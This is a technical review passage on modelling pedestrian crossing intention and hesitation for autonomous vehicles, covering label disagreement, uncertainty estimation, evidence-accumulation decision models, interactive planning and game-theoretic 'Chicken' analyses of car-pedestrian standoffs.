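If a car should yield whenever the chance of crossing is above about 1%, it has to slow down for people in a group where 9% cross. PedFormer did worst on this group, whose intentions observers could not read. It missed more than half of their crossings, compared with a third of the crossings by people who clearly seemed to want to cross. These percentages come from roughly 80 overlapping samples of perhaps a few dozen people at most, so the exact rates could easily change with more data.

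### Scoring a forecast against a split vote

If observers split evenly over the woman with one foot in the road, a model that is 95% sure she wants to cross has missed something. A test can penalise that by using a *soft label*, which records the proportion of people who voted yes instead of a single yes or no. The usual penalty is *log loss*. If a share *q* of observers say yes and the model's forecast is *p*, then

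loss = −[*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)]

The loss is smallest when *p* equals *q*. For an even split, *q* is 0.5:

| Forecast | Soft label of 0.5 | Label rounded to yes | Label rounded to no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 1.52 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The forecast of 0.5 scores clearly better against the soft label. If someone breaks the tie in favour of yes, the forecast of 0.95 scores much better, although nothing about the woman or the observers has changed.

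When Rasouli and colleagues trained their own intention model on PIE, they averaged the 15 graded answers for each pedestrian and rounded the average to a yes or a no. Suppose 60% of viewers typically answer yes for a certain kind of pause. Every example of it becomes a yes, and the model learns to be nearly certain about a case that two viewers in five would dispute. Training on the answer of one randomly chosen viewer each time would avoid this, because over many examples the labels would be about 60% yes and 40% no.

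With soft labels, a perfect forecast has a loss of 0.69 when observers split evenly and zero when they all agree, so a dataset with more disputed cases raises every model's average loss. Subtracting this minimum loss makes scores comparable across datasets. In the example, the forecast of 0.95 has a loss 0.83 above the minimum.

A vote share also differs from the probability of crossing. In PIE, people near the middle of the scale crossed in front of the car about 9% of the time, so a model that matched the votes perfectly would output 0.5 where the planner needs something like 0.09. The planner's threshold applies to the probability of crossing, and converting vote shares to that probability requires data on how often people with each vote share went on to cross.

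A split vote also doesn't show where the doubt comes from. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) deals with a simpler question, whether there is a pedestrian in the picture at all, and finds that annotators disagree mainly about distant, badly lit or half-hidden people. A better camera would settle most of those disputes but only some of the disputes about intention, because an undecided pedestrian would still be undecided in a sharper picture.

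### Models that report their own uncertainty

A forecast of 0.5 can mean that the evidence points both ways or that there is hardly any evidence. The model in *TrEP* (Zhang, Tian and Ding, 2023) separates these cases by assigning each possible answer an amount of evidence, which is zero or more. It adds 1 to each amount, then divides each result by their total to get the probabilities. The uncertainty is the number of possible answers divided by the same total. With no evidence either way, the total is 2, so the probability is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1. With 9 units of evidence on each side, the total is 20, so the probability is still 0.5 but the uncertainty is 0.1.

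Zhang and colleagues compared the model's uncertainty with the disagreement among human annotators, which the model had never seen. The correlation was an encouraging 0.60 on PSI, but −0.17 on PIE. They suggest that the model learned more about how people judge from PSI's frame-by-frame labels. A simpler possible explanation is that on PIE they trained the model on whether pedestrians crossed, whereas the annotators had voted on whether pedestrians wanted to cross. There is no strong reason to expect uncertainty about one to match uncertainty about the other.

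One of Zhang and colleagues' PIE examples shows an adult taking a child across the street. For the child, the model gave a probability of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 1. They attribute this partly to a lack of children in the training data. But when they watched the clip again, they saw the pedestrians and the car negotiating, with neither side firmly committed. PIE gives each person a single label, which cannot record this.

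Jing and colleagues weighted each training case according to how much its annotators disagreed. This raised accuracy on PSI by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points across four models, the best of which reached 62%. The method treats disputed cases as noise. It may improve predictions on clear cases, but it does not train the model to recognise disputed ones.

More recent work pays greater attention to uncertainty, but seldom to the observers' votes themselves. In *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion*, Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how far each new case lies from the ones the model learned from. When they set aside the 20% of cases that were riskiest by this measure, accuracy rose from 88.8% to 93.5% on the first version of PSI and from 70.8% to 75.2% on the larger second version. In one example, a pedestrian had paused near parked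 cars. The model gave a 0.40 probability of crossing and flagged the case as unusual, with a distance of 119 compared with about 27 for a clear crossing.

That is close to what a planner would want for a hesitant person, but there are reasons for caution. The model's inputs include cues such as gaze and hesitation taken from the annotators' written explanations, which a car on the road would not have. Removing the group of inputs that contains both the encoded text and facts about traffic cut accuracy on the first version from 88% to 73%. Ashayer and colleagues also trained on yes-or-no labels, which they softened slightly by the same rule whether the annotators had been unanimous or evenly split.

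Their calibration figures are also hard to interpret. On the second version, the predicted probability of crossing differed from the observed rate by an average of 0.19, even after correction. The gap they report for the first version, 0.36, cannot be right as described, because it would mean the mean squared error of the probabilities was at least 0.13, and they report 0.093.

Setting a case aside is easier in a test than on a street, where the car has to respond to every pedestrian. When uncertainty is high, the natural response is to slow down early, which gives the car more time to detect what the person does.

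General vision-language models have not solved the problem. The current version of the PSI paper tests several 2025 models, all of which had trouble working out which way the pedestrian was moving. In two scenes, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was uncertain whether the person would cross, but it recommended a different driving decision in each. Jing and colleagues regard this as inconsistent, but it need not be, because the sensible response to the same uncertainty depends on how far away the person is. These were selected examples, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

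New datasets still label actions as intentions. Takken and You label "crossing intention" in their 2026 night-time footage by whether the person crossed. *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026) labels virtual-reality recordings "cross" or "yield" by how fast the pedestrian moves over the next second. Someone who wants to cross but slows down to check the vehicle would count as yielding.

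### Does the car need to know what the pedestrian wants?

An engineer could reasonably reply that what matters is whether the person steps out, which a camera can record and a model can predict far more accurately than what the person wants. Even in the laboratory, researchers tend to measure the step. *Digital twin in virtual reality for human-vehicle interactions* (2023) times the moment when a participant enters the vehicle's lane, because the moment of decision is harder to measure. The measured benefit of estimating intention is also small. Rasouli and colleagues found that their intention estimates reduced the error in predicting a pedestrian's path 1.5 seconds ahead by 4%, while predictions of the car's own speed reduced it by 10%.

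This objection seems right for emergency braking. With a second left, the car should respond to the pedestrian's movement. The case for inferring intention is stronger earlier in the approach, and Zhang and colleagues cite research suggesting that human drivers need at least three seconds of foresight to plan around a pedestrian.

At that stage, intention is first useful for deciding whom the car should watch. York University's *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset* page lists 894 people who intended to cross but did not, and 429 who did not intend to. A model trained only on whether people crossed gets the label "no" for all 1,323, though viewers judged that about two thirds of them were waiting for a chance to cross.

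The second use is to predict how pedestrians would respond if the car braked. For *Can Reasons Help Improve Pedestrian Intent Estimation?* (Khindkar, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2024), five professional annotators added reasons to the PIE intention labels. For people who wanted to cross, the possible reasons included waiting for vehicles to slow down, waiting because the recording car was going fast, and giving way to that car. Someone waiting for the car to slow down will probably cross if it brakes, but two people chatting at the roadside will stay where they are, and the car will have stopped unnecessarily. The annotators saw the intention labels before choosing reasons, so the reasons aren't an independent check on those labels, but they do describe differences that a planner could use.

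A model could get the same benefit without estimating intention by predicting what she will do if the car brakes and what she will do if it keeps going. Both actions are observable in principle, so this would answer the engineer's objection and avoid the argument over votes. But a recorded encounter shows only how she responded to what the driver did, not how she would have responded to the other choice. For now, an estimate of what she wants is a rough substitute for that unobserved response.

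## Why do pedestrians hesitate, and can a model of their decision explain it?

A model of a pedestrian's decision could predict how she would have responded if the car had behaved differently, which recordings of traffic don't show. If the model correctly describes how people decide to step off the kerb when they see a car, an engineer can make the simulated car brake earlier and see when the pedestrian would cross. Most of the models that psychologists have built for this treat a hesitating pedestrian as someone who is still deciding.

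### Which gaps people accept

Traffic engineers call the choice of whether to cross *gap acceptance*. The gap is the time until the next vehicle reaches the crossing point, and a pedestrian accepts it by starting to cross. Many models estimate only the probability of acceptance, from the length of the gap and factors such as waiting time. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (Jayaraman, Tilbury and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the pedestrian decides when a gap opens and sticks to the decision until the gap closes. This makes prediction easier, but the model can't represent a pedestrian who wavers during a gap.

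Researchers can learn more from when people cross. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed an experiment in which 20 people in virtual-reality headsets stood at a zebra crossing and pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. The car approached at 25 or 50 kilometres an hour, and in some trials it braked to a stop. When it kept its speed, people accepted longer time gaps more often. For the same gap in seconds, they also tended to accept the gap more often when the car was faster, since it was farther away, but this trend fell just short of statistical significance in the small sample.

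When the car braked from 4.6 seconds away, its speed had opposite effects on early and late crossers. Early crossers went sooner in front of the fast car, presumably because it was farther away. Late crossers went sooner in front of the slow car, presumably because it already seemed to be stopping. The average crossing time hardly differed between the two speeds, so a model that predicted only averages would have missed both effects.

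### A decision that builds up over time

Psychologists developed *drift-diffusion models* for laboratory tasks such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving. The person collects noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold, and then acts. For a pedestrian, the evidence is whatever suggests that the gap is long enough or that the car is yielding. In its simplest form the model is

d*x* = *v* d*t* + *σ* d*W*

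Here *x* is the evidence collected so far, and d*x* is its change over a very short time d*t*. The *drift*, *v*, is the average rate at which evidence builds up. The last term is noise, where d*W* is a random step that averages zero and *σ* sets its size. The pedestrian steps out when *x* reaches a threshold, *a*.

Without noise, she steps out after *a*/*v* seconds. With a threshold of 1, that is 2 seconds if the drift is 0.5 per second and 10 seconds if it is 0.1. Anyone watching from the car would call the 10-second wait hesitation, although she follows the same rule in both cases.

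Noise makes the slow decision much harder to predict. With *σ* at 0.2 and the same threshold, the model gives:

| Drift per second | Average time to step out | Standard deviation | Chance of stepping out within 2 s | Within 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 s | 0.6 s | 56% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 10 s | 6.3 s | 0.4% | 3.5% |

A car that yields whenever the chance of a crossing exceeds 1% could ignore the hesitant pedestrian for two seconds after she begins to judge the gap, but not for three. However, a car can seldom detect when she began.

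A high threshold can also cause a long wait. Someone with a drift of 0.5 and a threshold of 5 also takes 10 seconds on average, because she needs more evidence before she moves. A single encounter isn't enough to distinguish her from the person with weak evidence, but many crossings would be, because her times would vary by little more than a second and the other person's by six.

These models assume that every pedestrian wants to cross, so they do not apply to people who have no wish to. The experiments behind them also give participants the task of crossing.

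### What pedestrians count as evidence

On a road, the drift changes from moment to moment because the car is moving. Pekkanen, Giles and colleagues (2021), in *Variable-Drift Diffusion Models of Pedestrian Road-Crossing Decisions*, calculate it from a score for how safe the gap looks:

*G* = *τ* + *b*₁(*d*/*u* − *τ*) + *b*₂(*r* + 1) + *b*₃*H*

The apparent time to arrival, *τ*, is the car's distance, *d*, divided by its current speed. The speed the pedestrian expects a car to travel there is *u*, which Pekkanen and colleagues set at 50 kilometres an hour. The rate at which *τ* is changing is *r*. *H* is 1 if a display on the car signals that it is yielding and 0 otherwise. The weights *b*₁ to *b*₃ come from fitting the model to people's crossing times. When *G* is above a critical value, the drift is positive and evidence for crossing builds up. When *G* is below that value, the evidence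 declines. Old evidence also fades with time.

The robotaxi 30 metres from the woman at the crosswalk is travelling at 30 kilometres an hour, so its apparent time to arrival is 3.6 seconds. A car at the expected 50 kilometres an hour would cover the same distance in 2.2 seconds, so the second term is negative (−1.4*b*₁) and lowers her score. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour from 50 metres away would also arrive in 3.6 seconds, but its second term would be zero. This is how the model reproduces people's preference for the faster car.

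The third term represents braking. At a constant speed, *τ* falls by one second every second, so *r* is −1 and the term is zero. If the robotaxi brakes steadily to stop exactly where she wants to cross, *τ* falls half as fast and the term is 0.5*b*₂. If it brakes steadily to stop 10 metres short of her, the term starts at 0.75*b*₂ and grows as the car gets closer. A car that delays braking gives her none of this evidence, which fits Elayan and Kontar's suspicion about the Washington pedestrians who kept slowing down in front of AVs.

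While a car keeps its speed, *G* falls steadily, so the drift may start out positive and then turn negative. A pedestrian who has almost reached her threshold by then will lose the evidence she has accumulated and wait for the car to pass, which could look to an observer like a change of mind.

### How well the theory holds up

A rival theory is that people go as soon as the gap looks long enough, without accumulating evidence over time. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 publications that apply accumulation models to traffic. Seven of them compared accumulation with a fixed threshold on what the person sees at that moment. Five favoured accumulation, one partly supported it, and one favoured the threshold. But the six that fully or partly supported accumulation all studied drivers, mostly braking or steering. The study that favoured the threshold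 was the only one of the seven about pedestrians, and its accumulation model used settings from an earlier study, which may have put that model at a disadvantage.

Brain recordings from pedestrians offer some support for the model. In one reviewed experiment, extra mental load slowed people's crossing decisions. The model best explained this as a weaker response to the same evidence, and electrical recordings from the scalp were consistent with that explanation. If this holds on the street, a pedestrian distracted by a phone will wait longer in front of the same gap. But this is a single study, and the field is small. Of the 28 publications, 23 share an author with the review, and only 10 tested an accumulation model on data or conditions not used to fit it.

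Researchers also disagree about how much evidence people need as time runs out. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, a study of drivers turning left across traffic, used a threshold that falls as the oncoming car gets closer, so that people settle for less evidence. The paper reports that this model also predicted decisions in conditions it was not fitted to. Theisen, Schießl and Einhäuser (2024), in *Pedestrians’ road-crossing decisions*, compared seven models with two thresholds, one for crossing and one for waiting. When they estimated the thresholds separately for each gap length, people needed the least evidence at medium gaps and more at short and long ones, which a threshold that only falls cannot produce.

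### What a model needs before it hesitates

Accumulation describes when people act but says little about why the evidence is weak. Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration*, looked for the reasons by building a simulated driver and pedestrian piece by piece. They started from five behaviours that other researchers had seen on real streets:

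- Pedestrians slow down before crossing in front of a car that is yielding.
- Pedestrians slow down before crossing in front of a car that is not yielding, even when the gap is long enough.
- Pedestrians start to cross before a yielding car has fully stopped.
- Drivers brake harder than they need to and stop short, which encourages the pedestrian to go.
- Drivers speed up to claim priority.

In the basic version of the model, each road user predicts half a second ahead and picks the movement with the highest value, counting progress as good and discomfort or a looming collision as bad. Simulated pedestrians slowed down in front of a yielding car and set off before it stopped. When beliefs about the other road user's intentions were added, pedestrians in some versions hesitated in front of a car that was not yielding, but no simulated driver stopped short. Looking only half a second ahead,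 the driver predicted no benefit from braking harder.

Markkula and colleagues then had the model calculate value over the whole encounter, and let the driver and pedestrian each predict how their own movement would change what was worthwhile for the other. Simulated drivers now stopped short of the pedestrian and, to a modest extent, sped up to claim priority. But no version that produced both behaviors made pedestrians hesitate in front of a car that kept its speed. The model had to include imperfect eyesight to reproduce that hesitation.

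An example with invented values shows why. Suppose the woman needs 3.5 seconds to cross and the car is 4 seconds away, but her view is noisy, so she may judge it to be 3, 4 or 5 seconds away. If a safe crossing is worth 1 and a collision −20, going is worth 1 at 4 or 5 seconds and −20 at 3 seconds, an average of −6. Her estimates are correct on average, but slowing down is the better choice because overestimating the gap is much worse than underestimating it. When Markkula and colleagues added the noise to the comparison of options instead of to the pedestrian's vision, walking speeds varied in both directions and nobody hesitated.

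On this account, a pedestrian who pauses at the kerb is responding sensibly to a car she cannot judge precisely. She need not be timid or undecided about where she is going. Designers should therefore be able to reduce hesitation by making AVs easier to judge.

### The test with 60 pedestrians

The next test used data from an earlier experiment in a pedestrian simulator at the University of Leeds, a 9 by 4 metre room with images projected on three walls and the floor. Sixty people watched two cars approach on a one-lane road and crossed between them if they felt comfortable. The cars came at 25, 30 or 35 miles an hour, with a gap of 2, 3, 4 or 5 seconds between them. In half the trials both cars kept their speed, and in the other half the second car braked steadily and stopped 2.5 metres from the crossing point. Markkula and colleagues used 7,200 trials, leaving out those in which the car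 displayed a message.

When the second car yielded, people crossed in two waves. Some crossed early, and more did so when the gap was longer. Most of the rest waited until the car had almost stopped. The way the car braked helps to explain the lull in between. In the trials at 30 miles an hour, the car began to brake 38.5 metres away, when its apparent time to arrival was 2.9 seconds. Four seconds later, it was 5 metres away and moving at about 3.5 metres per second, so its apparent time to arrival was only 1.4 seconds. By this measure, the car was becoming more threatening even as it braked to a stop. The apparent time began to rise only in the last second and a half.

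The two waves appeared only in versions of the model that added both evidence accumulation and Bayesian perception, which combines each noisy glimpse of the car with what earlier glimpses implied about its position and speed. Markkula and colleagues did not fit these versions to the crossing times, so the two waves were a real prediction. In a second experiment, 32 drivers and 32 pedestrians met 1,280 times in linked simulators. The simplest of these versions also predicted well how the gap and the presence of a zebra crossing affected how often the pedestrian went first.

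The model's drivers claim priority much less forcefully than human drivers do. Under some settings, simulated road users also stopped and never moved again, including pedestrians who stayed at the kerb after the car had stopped for them. Markkula and colleagues attribute this mainly to how they wrote the accumulation step, and they removed those settings before comparing the model with people. The good match therefore excludes the most hesitant simulated road users. They also accept that a quite different set of theories might explain the same behaviour equally well.

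### A simulated pedestrian that can turn back

In all of these experiments, people made one decision at the kerb, but someone who has already stepped onto the road can still run or retreat. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (September 2026) also covers what people do after stepping out. It extends the method of Wang and colleagues, who assume that people do the best they can with limited eyesight and reactions. A programmer gives the simulated pedestrian those limits and a points system, and reinforcement learning finds the highest-scoring behaviour by trial and error.

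The 2026 model simulates a pedestrian in the driving simulator CARLA. Every 0.3 seconds the pedestrian chooses whether to stop, walk, run or step back, with no rule that makes it hesitate. A change of movement takes effect about a third of a second later. The pedestrian receives noisy information about the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, up to 70 metres away. It gains 40 points for reaching the other side and loses 120 for a collision, with smaller penalties for near misses, for running and for every moment that passes.

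The model reproduces, at least in direction, all ten crossing behaviours that its developers took from the research literature. Six concern the decision to set off:

- It hesitates more often in dense traffic.
- It accepts shorter gaps after a long wait.
- It accepts longer gaps more often than short ones.
- It prefers the faster of two cars that are equally far away in seconds.
- It goes earlier when a yielding car approaches slowly.
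- It goes earlier when a yielding car stops farther away.

Once on the road, the modelled pedestrian sometimes turns back to the kerb, and it runs or steps back to avoid danger. It crosses wide roads in one go when traffic is light and lane by lane when traffic is heavy.

The count of ten out of ten overstates how well the model matches people. It treats crossing in one go and crossing lane by lane as separate behaviours, although they are opposite outcomes of one measurement. With each step from light to medium to heavy traffic, the odds of hesitating rose almost twelvefold, but the odds of running rose by only about 10%, which could be chance. For most of the behaviours, the test was only whether the model's behaviour changed in the same direction as people's, not by the same amount. Where human crossing times were available, from Wang and colleagues' 20 participants, the model reproduced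 the pattern but not the times themselves.

In the developers' own tally, which leaves out Markkula and colleagues' integrated model that also hesitates, the best earlier model reproduces four of the ten behaviours and CARLA's built-in walker reproduces three. In the same traffic, the new simulated pedestrian was hit in 7.5% of its crossings and the built-in walker in 23.3%. The new rate is a large improvement but still unrealistically high, since a person who crossed one road a day would be hit about 27 times a year.

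The points system may partly explain the simulated pedestrian's recklessness. The pedestrian loses 0.2 points for each second it waits, so a ten-second wait loses it 2 points. Being hit instead of getting across lowers its score by 160. A pedestrian who maximised those points would accept an extra 1.25% chance of being hit to save ten seconds, and the training method makes it even less patient because it values later points less. The cars it trained with also never deliberately gave way to pedestrians. An AV tested against this pedestrian would meet hesitation and retreat, which scripted walkers seldom show, but it would also meet far more recklessness than on a real street. Simulated people used to train an AV could be unrealistic in the same way.

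### Theory or data?

Researchers can model pedestrians using theories of perception and decision-making, or they can use *learned predictors*, which find patterns in recorded behaviour. According to Wang's (2026) doctoral thesis at Leeds, the theory-based models are usually easier to interpret but perform poorly in complex settings, while the learned ones predict well but need enough representative data.

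Theory-based models are most useful when data are scarce. Wang and colleagues fitted only two numbers for each participant, one for visual noise and one for discomfort at a looming car, from 14 crossings per person. Landry and Akhloufi's video model used tens of thousands of sequences, but much of its need for data comes from using video. A learned model can work with little data if someone has already chosen the right inputs. Jayaraman and colleagues trained a standard classifier on 1,703 gaps that 30 people had accepted or rejected in virtual reality, using seven measurements such as the car's distance and the time spent waiting. They combined it with a simple model of walking to forecast pedestrians' paths more than five seconds ahead, well beyond the one or two seconds usual for video models.

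The most direct comparison of how well models transfer to new situations concerns drivers rather than pedestrians. In *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic*, Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) adapted Markkula and colleagues' model to predict whether a driver would go in front of another car. They tested it against a simple regression and Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts paths. At German roundabouts, the adapted model's predicted paths were off by 1.08 metres on average, against 1.33 for the regression and 1.43 for the network. This is the theory's best result, but it also relied on Trajectron++. The cognitive model predicted whether and when the driver would go, and copies of Trajectron++ turned that prediction into a path.

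Schumann and colleagues also held out the least intuitive cases for testing, those in which drivers accepted very short gaps or refused very long ones. Here the cognitive model usually beat the regression, but it never did significantly better than Trajectron++ and was sometimes worse. Trajectron++ had the advantage of using positions in two dimensions, while the cognitive model used only distances along a line. The result supports the idea that theory makes a model more robust than a simple statistical fit, but not more robust than a good neural network.

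The learned models used to be much faster than the cognitive model. Schumann and colleagues had to make the cognitive model about 10,000 times faster before they could train and test it on most datasets, and fitting it is still cumbersome. It also works only when there are few possible outcomes, such as going first or second. Models like the 2026 pedestrian model avoid much of the computation at run time, because the slow part is the training, which produces a neural network.

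The strongest argument for learned predictors is that they can use many kinds of information. A pedestrian's age, whether she is using a phone or walking with someone, and whether the light is red may all affect her decision to cross. A model that receives only the positions and speeds of cars cannot use any of this. The pedestrian in the 2026 model does not respond to traffic lights. A video model is the more practical choice for predicting what a particular person will do in the next second or two.

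The theory-based models have a different advantage when a pedestrian hesitates. They can calculate her response both to a car that brakes and to one that keeps its speed. Researchers can check both predictions because people in the Leeds simulator faced the same speeds and gaps with a car that yielded and with one that kept going.

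## What changes when the car's own move affects what the pedestrian does?

A robotaxi has stopped for the woman with one foot in the road, and she hasn't moved. Its prediction software estimates a 30% chance that she will cross in the next few seconds. The car yields when that chance is above about 1%, so it stays where it is. She stays too, because she thinks it may pull away. Half a second later nothing has changed, so the software repeats its forecast and the car keeps waiting.

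The forecast could be accurate and still keep the car stuck. She would probably walk if the car made it obvious that it would stay, and would probably let it go first if it began to creep forward. The 30% is an average over both possibilities, so a planner that receives only this number has no information that the car's next move will largely determine what she does.

In nearly every study of robots moving among people before 2010, the robots predicted what the people would do and then planned around the prediction, according to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017). *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes AVs that do the same. They treat human-driven cars as moving obstacles to avoid, which is physically safe but makes the AVs defensive and hard to read.

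### Planning around the other person's response

An *interactive planner* predicts a separate response to each thing the car might do. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, starts from a game between two players who each have their own aims and do not fully know the other's. Solving the whole game takes too much computation. It also tends to have several solutions, and the robot can't tell which one the person has in mind. Dragan's group therefore assumes that the person treats the car's plan as fixed and picks the best reply to it. The car then chooses the plan *u* that gives the highest value of

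*R*(*u*, *h*(*u*))

Here *h*(*u*) is the person's best reply to the plan, and *R* is the car's score for the encounter, which rewards progress and penalises collisions. The car carries out the first step of the plan, observes what the person does, and recalculates. For the woman at the crosswalk, the best reply to "stay" might be to walk, and to "creep forward" it might be to wait, so either plan would end the standoff.

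Dragan's group tried this with human drivers in a simulator. The car sometimes merged in front of another driver because the driver could slow down. At an intersection where it was better for the other driver to go first, the car began to back up, which made room and showed that it was giving way, a signal nobody had programmed. The car scored significantly higher than when it treated drivers as obstacles.

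Planning around other people's reactions only works if the car predicts those reactions correctly. A driver who is looking at a phone won't slow down for a merging car, and a pedestrian who hasn't noticed the car won't wait for it. A driverless car that plans this way still needs a separate braking system that doesn't assume anyone will react.

Since recorded traffic can't show how people would react to a different car, engineers have to check such a planner with a *closed-loop test*, in which the machine's actions change what the other party does next. Chen, Zhao and Peng (2017), in *Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Encountering Pedestrians at Unsignalized Crossings*, built one from 2,973 encounters that sensors on university buses recorded at a crossing in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Each simulated pedestrian's walking speed depends on the distance and speed of the oncoming vehicle. The test compares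 an AV's driving strategy with a human-like one to find out whether the AV is too aggressive or too cautious. But each pedestrian keeps the same speed all the way across, so none hesitates or responds to a car that brakes late.

### The freezing robot problem

Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described a more general version of the standoff in 2010. In the *freezing robot problem*, a robot that always gives way makes little or no progress among people.

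Uncertainty can make a robot stop in a crowd. The further ahead it predicts, the larger the area that each person might occupy, until those areas cover every path. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that even perfect predictions would not solve this. When people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, a robot that knows their exact paths still finds no gap, because its forecast doesn't account for them stepping aside for it. Trying to avoid everyone can also be unsafe. In one cafeteria run, a robot hit the wall while trying to keep out of people's way.

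People get through crowds by making room for each other. Trautman's robot therefore predicted everyone's path together with its own, which allowed for the possibility that people would move around it. Trautman compared several planners over 488 runs in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the robot did about as well with the cooperative planner as when people steered it by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the cooperative one.

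Relying on people to step aside is riskier for a car than for a small indoor robot. If the robot wrongly predicts that someone will move, that person may get a bruise, so the error is tolerable.

### Will people take advantage of a car that always yields?

People can also make a robot freeze deliberately. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) argues that pedestrians now give way to cars even when they have priority, because a collision would hurt them far more than the driver, and the driver might be drunk or distracted. If a driverless car always obeys the law, a pedestrian can step out knowing that it will stop, as long as it has room to brake.

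Millard-Ball expects AVs to be slow in dense city centres as a result, and some trips to shift to walking and cycling. Planners could respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or accept the change and give more streets to pedestrians. The freezing robot delays its passengers but benefits people crossing the road, so whether it is a problem depends partly on whose time counts.

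The argument is a thought experiment, but there is some evidence that people behave this way. *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018) describes a several-week trial of automated minibuses in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. Once locals learned that the minibuses stopped for any obstacle, pedestrians and drivers regularly pushed in front of them. Some pedestrians did it for fun while commuters were on board. The paper gives no count of these incidents, so it is unclear how common such exploitation is.

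Pedestrians also need to know which cars drive themselves. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports that Millard-Ball expects people to remain cautious while human-driven and automated cars are hard to tell apart. Even if the woman at the crosswalk knows what kind of car she is facing, she may not trust it to stay still.

### The game of Chicken

In the game of *Chicken*, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If neither swerves, both lose far more. Game theorists use it to model any conflict in which each side wants the other to give way, but both fare worst if neither gives way.

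Suppose that a pedestrian and a car each decide once, at the same moment, whether to yield or press on. Yielding costs 1 second and a crash costs as much as losing *C* seconds. The table gives the seconds lost by the pedestrian, then by the car:

| | Car yields | Car presses on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian yields | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Pedestrian presses on | 0, 1 | *C*, *C* |

If the car presses on with probability *q*, the pedestrian loses 1 second by yielding and an average of *qC* seconds by pressing on. The two are equal when

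*q* = 1/*C*

The same calculation applies to the car. When each side presses on with probability 1/*C*, neither can do better by changing its own behaviour. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, and it is the only one in which both sides press on with the same probability.

| | *C* = 3 | *C* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Each side presses on | 33% | 1% |
| Both yield | 44% | 98% |
| Exactly one yields | 44% | 2% |
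| Crash | 11% | 0.01% |

If the car is certain to yield, *q* is zero. The pedestrian loses a second by waiting and nothing by pressing on, so pressing on is always the best reply. To give the pedestrian a reason to wait, the car must press on with a probability of at least 1/*C*.

The right-hand column shows a different problem. When a crash would be very harmful, both sides nearly always yield, so they avoid a crash but still haven't settled who goes first after one round.

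The game of chicken has two more equilibria, in which one side always goes and the other always yields. In one of them, the pedestrian goes and the car waits, which is roughly what the law requires at a crosswalk. The conclusion that a car should sometimes press on also requires a judgement that the passengers' delay matters enough, because the mathematics alone doesn't show it.

### Chicken, one step at a time

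Real encounters last several seconds, and both sides can adjust as they approach. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) introduced a model of this called *Sequential Chicken*. The car and the pedestrian move along two crossing lines of squares. On every turn, each chooses to go slow (one square) or fast (two squares) without knowing the other's choice.

Let *y* be the car's distance from the crossing point in squares and *x* the pedestrian's. The value of a position, *v*(*y*, *x*), is what each side can expect to gain or lose from there if both play as well as possible. It equals the value of a one-round game whose outcomes are the four positions that could come next:

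| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| Car slow | *v*(*y*−1, *x*−1) | *v*(*y*−1, *x*−2) |
| Car fast | *v*(*y*−2, *x*−1) | *v*(*y*−2, *x*−2) |

This definition is recursive, since each value depends on values closer to the crossing point. The computer starts at the end, where it is clear who has passed or crashed, and works backwards.

In one later version, the car and the pedestrian crash if both are on the last two squares, numbered 1 and 0. If both are three squares away and go fast, they crash at once. If both go slow, they are each two squares away, and every choice from there ends in a crash. They can avoid a crash only by choosing different speeds, so each goes slow about half the time. Farther away, each is less likely to go slow. Once one goes slow while the other goes fast, the tie is broken, and both go fast for the rest of the encounter.

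Fox and colleagues found that when the car and the pedestrian can signal only through their positions, the best strategies always include some chance of a collision. A car that could communicate in another way might not need the threat of a collision.

The results also depend on who has more to lose. In the one-round game, the *other* side's crash cost determines how often each side presses on. If a crash costs the pedestrian 1,000 seconds and the car 10, then in the equilibrium where both sides sometimes yield, the pedestrian presses on 10% of the time and the car only 0.1%. This is the opposite of what happens on most streets. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) reports that in Sequential Chicken the more vulnerable side yields more often. The rule for choosing among equilibria probably explains the difference between the two games.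 An engineer who used the game to control a car would have to justify that rule as well as the crash cost.

### How much do people mind a crash?

Researchers can estimate *C* by finding the value that best reproduces how people play. Camara and colleagues first had 16 people play a board game in pairs, choosing their speeds with cards. The best-fitting penalty for crashing was about zero. Players crashed more often in a second version, where the first to cross won two chocolates, the second won one, and neither won any if they crashed.

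The estimates rose as the experiments became more realistic, though not steadily. When pairs of people walked towards a crossing point in a laboratory, their behaviour implied that they considered a collision about as bad as a 3-second delay. When people met a virtual car through a headset, the estimate was close to infinite.

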